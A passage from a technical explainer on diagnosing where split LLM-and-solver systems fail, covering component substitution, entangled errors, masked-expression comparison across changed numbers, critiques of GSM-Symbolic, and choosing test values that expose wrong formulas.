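The first line is only a comment, and the second is not valid Python, so the program fails at the first question in the table. But the model correctly left out the 11 and the 17, used the 21 and the 7, and chose subtraction. An engineer who saw only a wrong answer might have concluded that the extra numbers caused the error.

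This example also conflicts with another result in the paper. Dutta and colleagues report that 9% of the Python programs had invalid syntax before training and 0% did afterwards. But they label this example, which the trained system produced, as "Wrong code syntax". The zero may be rounded or come from a different set of problems, but they do not explain the discrepancy. Readers should not conclude that training removed all syntax errors.

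In the other problem, 12 people are on a bus, 4 more get on, and each bus can hold no more than 36. How many people are on the bus now?

```
x1 = 12
x2 = 4
if x1 + x2 > 36:
    return "The bus is overcrowded."
```

Dutta and colleagues classify this as an irrelevant answer because the program tests whether the bus is overcrowded, but the program gives no answer. The sum is 16, the condition is false, and the function ends without returning anything, so Python prints `None`. Because the program runs to completion, it counts as a success in the execution rate. The fault appears only at the second question, when someone compares the program with the text. An automatic check that the output is a number could have flagged this case without using the text.

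A loop that returns the interpreter's error message to the model might have been enough to fix the first program's invalid syntax. The second program produces no error message, so it needs a different repair.

### Where recent systems fail

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 sorted the failures of larger systems by stage. The percentages in the table are shares of the failures, not of all problems.

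| System | Shares of failures |
|---|---|
| ProofFlow, strongest set-up | 83% translation into Lean, 12% writing the proof, 5% the original text |
| Xu and colleagues, small models | 60–80% expressions that do not run |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o | Mostly expressions that run but are wrong, or misreported results |
| Ni and colleagues, GPT-4 | 37% no program survived, 31% all survivors wrong, 31% a right answer lost the vote |

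*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates written mathematical proofs into Lean one step at a time. One model translates each step into a Lean statement, and another tries to prove it. A program then assigns a cause to each failed step. It first checks a score from 0 to 1, based on a language model's judgement, for how faithfully the Lean statement matches the text. If the score is below 0.6, the program attributes the failure to the translation. If the score is higher but the proof fails, the system tries to prove the statement's negation. If that succeeds, the program attributes the failure to the original text. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to the model that writes the proofs.

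This method also works by elimination, and it can identify the wrong component when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose the translation drops a condition such as "*n* is positive" and still scores 0.7. The Lean statement may now be false, and the system could prove its negation and wrongly attribute the error to the mathematician's original text. The shares of failures attributed to proof-writing and to the original text may therefore include some mistranslations.

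A component's share of failures can also rise when the component fails less often. Cabral and colleagues ran ProofFlow once with fast models and once with slower models that reason at length before answering. With the slower models, translation failures fell from 46.5% of all steps to 38.9%. But their share of the failures rose from 70% to 83%, because proof-writing failures fell much further, from 19.6% to 5.6%. A developer who looked only at the shares might think that translation had become worse.

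Xu and colleagues found that small models mostly fail earlier than GPT-4o does. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were often not proficient enough in the solvers' languages to write valid expressions, and the full system answered 8% to 26% of a mixed set of problems correctly. Training the models on about 5,000 of GPT-4o's translations raised accuracy to 41% to 60%.

Sorting the failures also explained an odd result in the same study. On puzzles about putting objects in order, GPT-4o did worse with three objects than with five or seven. The extra failures occurred before translation, when the model misidentified the type of problem and therefore chose the wrong solver, so better translation would not have prevented them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the shorter puzzles gave the model too few clues.

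In the system built by Ni and colleagues, 16 of GPT-4's 51 failures came from the step that chose among the programs' answers, not from the language component or the solver. In each case, at least one program had produced the right answer, but more of them agreed on a wrong one. Any step that chooses among several expressions is a separate component and needs its own row in the engineer's table.

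### Replacing one component's output

Sorting failures shows where they occur but not how much a repair would help, which *component substitution* measures directly. An engineer replaces one component's output with a correct one, runs the rest of the system as usual, and compares the final results.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) developed the method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, using a system that writes captions for images. Earlier researchers had replaced components with people to measure how much each component's imperfections reduced a system's performance. Nushi and colleagues used people to simulate particular repairs, alone and in combination. The captioning system's three components were a visual detector, which listed words for what it found in the image; a language model, which turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the image; and a reranker,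 which chose the caption that fitted best.

Crowdworkers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images. They added or removed words in the detector's list, crossed out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. After each correction, the researchers reran the remaining components and asked workers to rate the new captions.

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
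|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. Correcting the language model alone added only 1.5 points, mainly because most captions with bad grammar had other faults too.

The method requires components with clearly separate inputs and outputs that people can read and correct, and a split system has these. The engineer takes a sample of problems, has an expert write the correct expression for each, and runs the solver on those expressions. The expert's time is likely to be the main expense. The full set of corrections for the captions cost $1,850, even though ordinary crowdworkers could make them.

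A solver's output is correct if it is the correct result for the expression the solver received. Replacing that output with the right answer to the original question can wrongly blame the solver for a failure. If the watermelon program adds the pumpkins and the interpreter returns 78, changing 78 to 48 makes the final answer right, but the interpreter was not at fault.

The other mistake is to give the model more than the missing information. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested how well models turn questions in Indian languages into SQL. One model, Qwen3 8B, scored 12.3 points lower on these questions than on the same questions in English. To find out why, the researchers gave it the correct tables, the correct values to filter by, or both. But telling a model that the value is "Assam" also tells it that the query needs a filter on that value, so the improvement is an upper limit on what a better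 value-finding component could achieve.

It is also worth testing repairs together, because their separate effects may not add up. In the study, the gap narrowed to 10.6 points with the correct tables, 10.0 with the correct values, and 10.6 with both. Adding the two separate improvements would have predicted 8.3. Most of the gap remained in every case, so its main cause was probably something else.

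### Failures that belong to no single component

Sometimes several components contribute to a failure. The captioning system described one image as a blender sitting on top of a cake, although there was no blender. The detector listed "blender", but with a low score of 0.57. The language model turned the word into an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the detector's low score. Nushi and colleagues call components *entangled* when, as here, their influences on the result cannot be separated.

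To see how entanglement affects the numbers, suppose a split system has a language component that sometimes writes wrong expressions and a solver with a strict time limit.

| Set-up | Right answers |
|---|---|
| As built | 70% |
| Correct expressions | 92% |
| Unlimited solver time | 74% |
| Both | 100% |

Giving the solver correct expressions adds 22 points and giving it unlimited time adds 4, but doing both adds 30, which is 4 more than the sum. Those 4 points come from problems that need both repairs. For example, the language component may leave out a constraint from a timetable problem, and the complete version may take the solver longer than the limit allows. The engineer can't attribute these points to either component alone, and the order of the repairs changes how much each one appears to contribute. Extra time appears to be worth 8 points if the engineer corrects the expressions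 first, but only 4 if the engineer extends the time first.

One way to divide the total is to average over both orders, which gives 26 − 2 = 24 points to the expressions and 6 to the solver time. This average is called the Shapley value, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method that uses it to detect when steps duplicate or depend on each other. Splitting the shared points equally is a convention and doesn't show that each component caused half of them.

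The 4 points also equal the share of problems that need both repairs minus the share that either repair alone would fix. Some problems may be of the second kind. For example, if an expression is correct but slow, the solver could finish with either a better expression or more time. If 2% of problems are like this, then 6% need both repairs, and the totals in the table stay the same. An engineer can tell these cases apart only by keeping the result for every problem under all four set-ups.

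The captioning results have the same limitation. The three corrections added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points when made separately, or 27.5 in total, and 29.1 when made together. The small difference of 1.6 points doesn't show that the components hardly affected one another, because it is an average over 1,000 images. The corrections may have helped each other on some images and interfered with each other on others, so that the effects cancelled out.

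Some corrections made captions worse. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list changed the caption from a teddy bear sitting on a computer to a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model gave a bear in glasses such a low probability that it added a person. Nushi and colleagues use the term *non-monotonic error* for cases where improving one component's output makes the final result worse. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. The difference is only seven images, but individual cases like the teddy bear show that the effect is real.

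The same thing can happen in a split system if one component compensates for a consistent error in another. Suppose the language component always writes 20% as `20`, and a developer has set the reporting step to divide the result by 100. For 20% of 50, the solver returns 1,000 and the system correctly reports 10. If an engineer substitutes the correct expression, `0.20 * 50`, the solver returns 10 and the system reports 0.1. The engineer might conclude from this test that the original expression was better, when the actual fault is a mismatch in units between the two components.

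For these reasons, *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) recommends cautiously reporting the result of a substitution as the stage's sensitivity, which is the error rate before the change minus the error rate after it. In the example above, that is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22 for supplying correct expressions and 0.30 − 0.26 = 0.04 for allowing unlimited time. A positive sensitivity shows that this particular change reduces errors, but not that the stage is the only root cause. If the language component's output varies between runs, the engineer also has to average over several runs.

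Failures that no single component explains can also come from errors in the test itself. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) gave six models difficult mathematics problems along with the intermediate steps. In the largest group of failures, the model could solve every step separately but not the whole problem, however much help it received. Some of these were real failures to combine the steps, but others came from grading errors or from lists of steps that left out a necessary one. It makes sense to rule out such errors before concluding that the components interact.

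### Automating the diagnosis

Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Most of this work diagnoses teams of AI agents that pass messages to one another, which is harder than diagnosing a split system. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the step that caused each failure in the Who&When benchmark.

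| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the differences between these models mean little. But the models identified the right agent much more often than the right step. Knowing the agent may be enough for a developer deciding which component to work on.

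The models may also hold information that doesn't appear in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several small models as they processed the logs. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best of three prompts. This approach requires access to the model's internals and logs where people have already marked the faulty step.

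Other methods make substitutions automatically. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run with several alternatives in turn, reruns the later steps each time, and identifies the step as the cause if any alternative makes the final answer correct. In a split system, this could point to the wrong component, because replacing any late step with the correct final number would fix the answer even if the error came earlier. A developer can guard against this by allowing only replacements that are correct for the input the component received.

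*SETA* (2026) does not need correct outputs. It changes the input slightly, checks whether each component's output changes as it should, and uses the deviations to assign each component a share of the blame. Because the shares always add up to 100%, the method cannot show when a combination of components caused a failure. In the timetable example, it would have to divide the 4 shared points between the language component and the solver.

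Automatic methods also need to define the faulty step, and their definitions differ. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest step whose error led to the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the first step after which every possible continuation fails. In the invented log from the previous section, the first attempt crashed, and the second ran but counted the wrong crop. If the system allowed only two attempts, the failure became inevitable at the second, because a correct second attempt was still possible after the crash.

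Much of the difficulty in finding which component caused a failure comes from logs in which every step is ordinary text. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a method that makes these logs easier to judge. A model first writes rules that a correct run should follow, and software checks every step against them. A second model then judges the results of those checks instead of the raw log.

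In a split system, software can check from the log whether the expression ran, whether the solver finished and, for simple outputs such as numbers, whether the final answer matches the solver's result. A person or a model still has to judge whether the expression is right.

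## Testing with changed numbers and wording

Engineers can look for shortcuts by giving the language component the same problem twice with different numbers and comparing the two formal expressions it produces. The expressions should differ only in their numbers. Ordinary software can check whether they have the same structure, although a person or a model has to judge whether either one is right.

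### Building a template and its variants

The engineer first turns the problem into a *symbolic template*. Slots replace the names and numbers, so one solution covers every version. For the watermelon problem, the template could look like this:

```
text        {name1} grew {a} watermelons and {b} pumpkins.
            {name2} grew {c} watermelons.
            How many watermelons are there altogether?
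solution    a + c
conditions  a, b and c are different whole numbers from 2 to 60
```

The conditions keep the problem sensible. If children share sweets equally, for example, the number of sweets has to be divisible by the number of children. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built 100 templates from GSM8K questions. They used software to confirm that none of the original numbers remained in the template, that those numbers met its conditions, and that its solution gave the original answer. They then read ten generated versions of each template. After running the models, they reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

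The number slots in a question need different values so that software can distinguish them. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) reproduces a GSM8K question in which Judy teaches dance classes of 15 students and charges each student $15. If a program contains `15`, software cannot determine whether it means students or dollars. The paper's changed version removes this ambiguity by using 25 students per class and a $35 fee.

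The engineer then runs the original and the variant with the same settings and masks the constants, which means replacing each number in the expression with the name of its slot. Here is the result for a language component that, like the pupil described earlier, always adds the largest number to the smallest:

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Values | a = 37, b = 30, c = 11 | a = 5, b = 30, c = 11 |
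| Expression | `37 + 11` | `30 + 5` |
| Masked expression | a + c | b + a |

The comparison should ignore differences that don't affect the result, such as variable names or the order of a sum. One simple method is to run the original program with the variant's numbers. Here, that gives 5 + 11 = 16, but the variant's own program gives 35, so the formulas differ. Even if the results agree, the formulas may still differ on other values.

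Some constants in a program have no slot, such as a correct 7 for the days in a week, which should be the same in both versions. Others are copying errors, as when a model turns 1,337,042 into 13,337,042. Shrestha and colleagues found 4 such errors in 100 responses by the model Qwen 2.5 7B to problems with numbers in the millions. The comparison should flag any constant that comes from neither the text nor general knowledge.

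A language model may also write different programs for the same text on different runs. The engineer should therefore run each version several times and check whether the formulas differ more between versions than between runs of one version.

### What each outcome means

| Masked original | Masked variant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| a + c | a + c | The formula is right both times |
| a + c | a + b | The numbers affected the choice of formula |
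| a + b + c | a + b + c | The language component misreads the problem in the same way each time |

If only the numbers changed and repeated runs give the same formulas, a change in their structure means the language component used the numbers to choose the formula. That change doesn't show exactly which rule the component followed. The second row could come from adding the largest number to the smallest, or from adding the first two numbers whenever the first is below 10.

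The third row shows a stable misreading, which masked comparison cannot detect because the structure never changes. Checking against the template's solution does detect it, because the component answers 78 and 46 instead of 48 and 16. But users' questions come without a correct solution to check against, and a component that always counts the pumpkins would pass a masked comparison on every question of this kind.

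Even the first row doesn't rule out a shortcut, since adding the first and last numbers gives a + c for any values. Moving Sandy's sentence to the front exposes this shortcut because the numbers then appear in the order c, a, b, and the same rule gives c + b, which wrongly includes Jason's pumpkins. Rewording needs a more careful check than renumbering, because a small change in phrasing can alter the question.

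### MRKL's experiments with numbers and phrasing

Karpas and colleagues tested how changes in numbers and wording affect the part of MRKL that extracts numbers and operations for the calculator. In five experiments, they trained this extractor, which is based on a 7-billion-parameter model, on one kind of question and tested it on others.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers | Numbers with up to nine digits | 98–100% |
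| Numbers in digits | Numbers in words | 15.6% |
| Numbers in words | Numbers in digits | 98.7% |
| One phrasing | Four other phrasings | 73–100% |
| Addition | Subtraction | 96% |
| Addition | Division | 48% |
| Single operations | A sum containing a product | 1% |

The first result looks impressive beside GPT-3's scores of 80.4% on three-digit additions and 9.3% on five-digit ones, though GPT-3 had to do the arithmetic itself. The result shows that the extractor had not simply memorized the sums in its training data. But each version of the experiment used only one operation and one phrasing, such as "How much is 58 plus 12?", so the extractor only had to copy two numbers into a fixed formula. The experiment therefore could not show whether the extractor would use a shortcut to choose the formula.

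The results for digits and words in the previous section do reveal a weakness. The extractor trained on digits had probably learned to pick out strings of digits instead of quantities. An extractor trained on words handled digits almost perfectly, so a developer who tested only that case would have missed the weakness. When Karpas and colleagues gave the model ten examples in its prompt instead of training it, accuracy on additions written in words fell from 100% for two-digit numbers to 38% for six-digit numbers and 0% for nine-digit numbers.

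After training on questions like "How much is 8 over 2?", the extractor scored at least 97.7% on all but two of the new phrasings. Both exceptions were unfinished sentences. It scored 86.3% on "The difference between 8 and 2 is" and 72.7% on "The ratio of 8 and 2 is". The second score had a standard deviation of 46.5 points over three to five training runs, so at least one run must have failed badly. A developer who trained the extractor only once could have seen either a very good score or a very poor one.

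In the fourth experiment, an extractor trained only on additions scored 96% on subtractions. It would have failed nearly every one if it had simply written a plus sign for every question. It did much worse on division, and an extractor trained only on division scored 23% on multiplication. Karpas and colleagues also trained extractors on about half of 29 two-operation formulas and tested them on the rest. Average accuracy was above 90% for 22 of the formulas and lowest, at 28.8%, for (A + B) × C.

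In the final experiment, the extractor trained on single operations and was tested on two at once. It scored 1% on questions of the form "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" but 99.6% on "How much is the sum of 2 times 4 and 8?" Both contain a sum and a product, so the extractor could combine these operations only in some phrasings. Karpas and colleagues point out that it failed on questions that name each operation before its numbers. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the extractor scored 78.4% on similarly phrased questions about the sum of a number and a ratio.

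Masked expressions would have helped distinguish two kinds of error here. The right answer to the first question is 2 + 4 × 8 = 34. An extractor that writes (2 + 4) × 8 has combined the operations incorrectly, while one that writes 2 + 4 has stopped after the first operation. The paper reports only accuracy, which doesn't separate these errors.

### Separating the numbers from the result

Undivided models give no formula to compare, so researchers have had to infer from the answers how the numbers affect a model. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, describe each problem in four parts:

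```
template    Mark has n1 trees in his backyard. If he plants
            n2 more, how many trees will he have?
operands    n1 = 12, n2 = 13
operations  add the first operand to the second
result      25
```

The operands should affect the model's answer only through the result. If the second operand changes from 13 to 14, the answer should change from 25 to 26. If the operands change to 20 and 5, the answer should stay at 25. This gives two measures:

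- total effect = how often the model's answer changes when the operands change freely
- direct effect = how often it changes when the operands change but the correct result does not

A robust model has a high total effect and a direct effect near zero. Stolfo and colleagues measured the effects of wording in the same way. They measured the direct effect by swapping the template for one that required the same operations on the same numbers, and the total effect by allowing the new template to require different operations.

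The tests used 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three, and measured changes in the answers and confidence of thirteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Most of the smaller models changed their answers almost as often when the right answer stayed the same as when it changed. On problems with two operands, the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003, had a direct effect of only 0.17, meaning that it gave different answers in 17% of the pairs where the right answer was the same. With three operands, this rose to 87%.

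That figure could reflect either of two faults. The model may have used the numbers to choose a formula, or it may have chosen the right formula both times and miscalculated. In a split system, the masked expression shows the operations, so the engineer can identify the first fault without holding the result constant.

The study also gives a reason to change both numbers and wording. The GPT-2 models and the other models without instruction training were more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the numbers, while the Davinci models were more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the wording.

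### Larger numbers

The PAL paper introduced GSM-Hard, a set of GSM8K questions with larger numbers. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports that the larger numbers cut PAL's accuracy by 14.3% and chain of thought's by about 70%. Both methods used OpenAI's Codex, which could not reliably calculate with large numbers without PAL's code interpreter.

Large numbers can also lead a model to choose the wrong formula, an error that a solver cannot correct. Shrestha and colleagues measured this in undivided models by a method close to masked comparison. They took 100 GSM8K questions and generated 5,000 variants at each of six levels. The first level kept the original number of digits, and the sixth used numbers from 1 million to 10 million. For each wrong answer, GPT-4o rewrote the model's reasoning as Python code, correcting any miscopied numbers, and an interpreter ran the code. If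 the code gave the right answer, the researchers classified the error as one of calculation or copying. Otherwise, they classified it as a logical error, which includes choosing the wrong formula. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and found 197 correct.

| Model | Logical errors, level 1 | Logical errors, level 6 | Calculation and copying errors, level 1 | Calculation and copying errors, level 6 |
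|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini (100 problems per level) | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

A calculator would have removed most of the errors in the last two columns but none of the logical errors. In the smaller models, logical errors increased with the size of the numbers, although the questions needed the same reasoning at every level. GPT-4o and o3-mini showed no such trend.

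Gemma 2 2B was less likely to reason correctly when the numbers were larger, but it could still do so on most problems. With one attempt per problem, its reasoning was right on 74 of 100 level 1 problems and 59 of 100 level 6 problems. With 48 attempts per problem, it reasoned correctly at least once on 92 of the level 1 problems and 94 of the level 6 problems. An engineer who ran each version of a problem only once could therefore miss the effect of the numbers in some pairs and mistake random variation for an effect in others.

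Making the numbers larger can also make a problem's story absurd. In one level 6 problem from the experiment, Judy teaches 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday. A model might produce a different formula because the number is long or because the story is absurd, and these results don't distinguish the two. A tester who wants to know how a system will handle real questions should keep the values plausible.

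### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Mirzadeh and colleagues kept their numbers closer to the originals. They generated 50 versions of each of 100 templates and tested 25 models, all of which worked in ordinary language without a solver. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these models, including on a variant with an irrelevant clause in each question.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
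|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

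The evidence from the changed numbers is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Each model's original score rests on only 100 questions, so chance could move it by several points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) tested each model separately in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) and found no statistically significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Across all the models, they found some evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact. In a revised version of their paper, they accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

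The new versions also required harder arithmetic. One of the original questions involves 62 toys, but its template only allows numbers between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three necessary sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although one template may not represent the other 99.

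Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models and confirmed that the numbers in the new versions were generally larger. Their analysis accounted for versions of the same template being similarly difficult. They found a significant change in accuracy for 8 models, but for 4 of these the change was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers.

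They also had the 8 models write Python functions for an interpreter to run, which turned them into split systems. The size of the numbers then had no significant effect. The change from original to new versions remained significant for only one model, Phi-3.5-mini, with one of two Python prompts (p = 0.0495, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). This fits the explanation that much of the drop came from arithmetic. But because the researchers had selected these models for their significant results, a few would probably not have reached significance in any second test.

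### Irrelevant clauses

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding irrelevant clauses to the problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Masked comparison works well for clauses that add a number that should not affect the result. The engineer gives that number its own slot, *d*. If the original expression is a + b + 2a and the new one is a + b + (2a − d), software can report the exact change without being given the right answer.

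Using a solver did not prevent earlier models from losing accuracy when questions were changed. Kutakh summarizes results from GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark that changes GSM8K questions in eight ways. When the numbers changed, accuracy fell by 11.8% for program-based models and 14.0% for chain of thought. When the questions contained unnecessary information, it fell by 40.6% to 43.9% for program-based models and by 31.8% to 39.4% for chain of thought. As with the pumpkins, the solver cannot detect that a number in the program is irrelevant.

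More recent work gives reason to ask whether the added clauses were irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (a frontier model at the time). Because Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Across all 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

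GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were irrelevant and kept only 117. For example, it kept a clause about a discount for buying at least 50 anchors, in a problem where the buyer bought fewer. It removed a clause about the items having cost €12 each the month before, which left the problem with two possible prices. On the 117 questions, the drop was between 0 and 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero for all three models.

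The original study included GPT-4o, and the new test used the version that was current when that study came out, so the difference cannot be entirely due to newer models. Many of the original failures were probably reasonable responses to ambiguous questions. The filtering may have made the test easier, though, since if one model recognizes a clause as irrelevant, other models can probably ignore it too. When a second AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, the drop was still indistinguishable from zero.

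Before adding a clause meant to be irrelevant, an engineer should ask several people whether it could change the answer. If they disagree, the formula may change only because the text can be read in two ways.

### Does the split still help?

Kutakh compared systems with and without a solver on 1,000 pairs of original and changed questions from GSM-Symbolic, using Claude Haiku 4.5 throughout. The model reasoned in ordinary language in the first set-up, wrote a single Python program in the second, as in PAL, and wrote code one step at a time in the third, seeing each result before continuing. A pair "broke" if the system answered the original question correctly and the changed one incorrectly, and was "fixed" if the reverse happened.

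| Set-up | Original | Variant | Drop in points | Pairs broken | Pairs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Step-by-step code | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The set-ups with a solver were slightly less accurate on both versions, had larger drops and broke more pairs, although they also fixed more. Kutakh tested whether the proportions of broken, fixed and unchanged pairs differed between set-ups, using a chi-square test, and got a p-value of .096. If the set-ups were equally robust, differences at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

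As Kutakh acknowledges, a chi-square test assumes that each set-up received a separate group of questions, but all three received the same ones. A paired test such as McNemar's would account for this by counting only the pairs on which two set-ups differ. Written reasoning broke 18 pairs and the single program broke 31. If all 18 were among the 31, the two would differ on 13 pairs, all broken only by the program, and the p-value would be about 0.0002. If they broke no pairs in common, the comparison would be 31 against 18, with a p-value of about 0.09. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth, and the chi-square test gives the same result in both.

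A paired test alone would not be enough, because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates. In the template for Problem 91, Allan has 40 cannolis and buys 60 more, along with "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". Each set-up with a solver failed on 9 of this template's 11 variants, while written reasoning failed on 2. Without this template, the number of broken pairs would be about 16 for written reasoning, 22 for the single program and 16 for step-by-step code. The template therefore accounts for about half of the single program's disadvantage and all of step-by-step code's. An analyst can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole templates instead of individual pairs, as Długosz and colleagues did.

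Problem 91 is also ambiguous. Allan buys 20 corns if "the number of cannolis" means the 60 he has just bought, but 60 corns if it means the 100 he now owns. Both a program and written reasoning have to use one reading, but neither choice is clearly an error.

Problem 45 shows why someone has to read the cases where the formula stays the same. Pat's flower bed is 111 feet long, the flowers grow 12 inches wide, and Pat leaves 1.5 feet between plants. Pat already has 17 flowers, and more cost $6 each. All three set-ups failed on every version. On this one, they answered about $162 instead of the expected $342. Kutakh treats this as a failure of understanding but suggests that the question may be at fault. The arithmetic supports the second explanation. The expected answer comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the flowers. Allowing 2.5 feet for each flower and its gap gives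 44 flowers, of which Pat has to buy 27, for $162. The set-ups may therefore have read the problem correctly, and the answer key may be wrong.

Familiarity with the questions is another possible confound. A model that saw the original questions in training may score too high on them, so the drop partly measures memory. Shrestha and colleagues found a possible sign of this in o3-mini, which wrote an average of 253 tokens (short pieces of text) for the original questions and 288 for versions that replaced the numbers with others of the same length. Kutakh's variants may have been familiar too, because GSM-Symbolic was public before Haiku 4.5's training data ended. Memorized answers would probably help written reasoning more than code, since a model that remembers an answer still has to write a working program. An engineer can reduce both problems by writing private templates and comparing two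 new versions with each other instead of with a published original.

For school arithmetic, these results give little reason to expect a solver to improve a current model's accuracy or make it more robust to changed numbers. Haiku 4.5 gained nothing from the solver, and o3-mini made at most two calculation or copying errors per 100 problems at any level, even with numbers in the millions. The results are weaker evidence about tasks with long calculations or large databases, where models are more likely to need a solver.

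The split still makes the failures easier to study. For each of the 31 pairs that broke with a single program, an engineer could mask the constants in both programs and see whether the formula had changed. Kutakh reports only whether the answers were right, so this analysis remains to be done. For the 18 pairs that broke with written reasoning, the engineer would first have to extract a formula from the prose, as Shrestha and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and then check that it matched the prose.

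## Choosing test values that expose a wrong formula

The formulas x + y and x × y both give 4 when x and y are 2, but they give 8 and 15 when x is 3 and y is 5. A language component that writes the wrong formula can therefore reach the right answer by coincidence, and a test reveals the mistake only if the tester picks values for which the right and wrong formulas give different answers.

A *distinguishing instance* is a set of input values for which a right and a wrong formal expression give different answers. For these two formulas, (3, 5) is a distinguishing instance and (2, 2) is not. A database query takes the contents of the tables as its input, so an instance for a query is a whole database, though it may have only a few rows.

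### Rerunning one expression on new values

The tests in the previous section had the language component write a new expression for each version of a problem. To check whether a wrong expression gave the right answer by coincidence, an engineer can keep that expression and run it on new values without calling the language model again. This is fast, takes little compute, and prevents random variation between the model's runs from affecting the result. For the watermelon program, software changes the lines that assign 37 and 11, runs the rest unchanged, and compares the output with the template's solution, a + c.

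Dutta and colleagues give an example that suits this test. Debby drank 109 bottles of water a day, and her bottles lasted 74 days. How many had she bought? Shortened, SyReLM's program looks like this:

```
x1 = 109   # bottles Debby drank per day
x2 = 74    # days the bottles lasted
total_bottles = x1 * x2
bottles_bought = total_bottles - 109*74
print(bottles_bought)
```

The program prints 0 instead of 8,066. Dutta and colleagues explain that the model correctly calculated how many bottles Debby drank but did not recognize that she had bought the same number. Many wrong formulas could give 0, so the output alone says little about the mistake. New values narrow it down:

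| x1 | x2 | Program prints | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 74 | 0 | 8,066 |
| 110 | 74 | 74 | 8,140 |
| 5 | 3 | −8,051 | 15 |

The result is always 8,066 too low, so the multiplication is right and the program subtracts a constant that the model copied from the question.

Copied constants are harder to notice when the answer is right. If the fourth line were `bottles_bought = 109*74`, the program would print 8,066 and pass any check of the answer. It would still print 8,066 if the values were changed to 5 and 3.

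The engineer has to decide which numbers to replace. Changing only the lines that assign values exposes the copied constants. Changing every 109 and 74 in the program would turn `109*74` into `5*3`, and this second program would give the right answer every time. Its formula is right, but it doesn't use the program's variables. This is harmless if the system answers each question once, but not if someone saves the program to reuse with other values.

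Changing one value at a time can expose a wrong formula even when nobody knows the right answer. If the watermelon program counts the pumpkins, raising the number of pumpkins from 30 to 31 raises the result from 78 to 79. Anyone who has read the question can see that the result should not change.

### How much random values can guarantee

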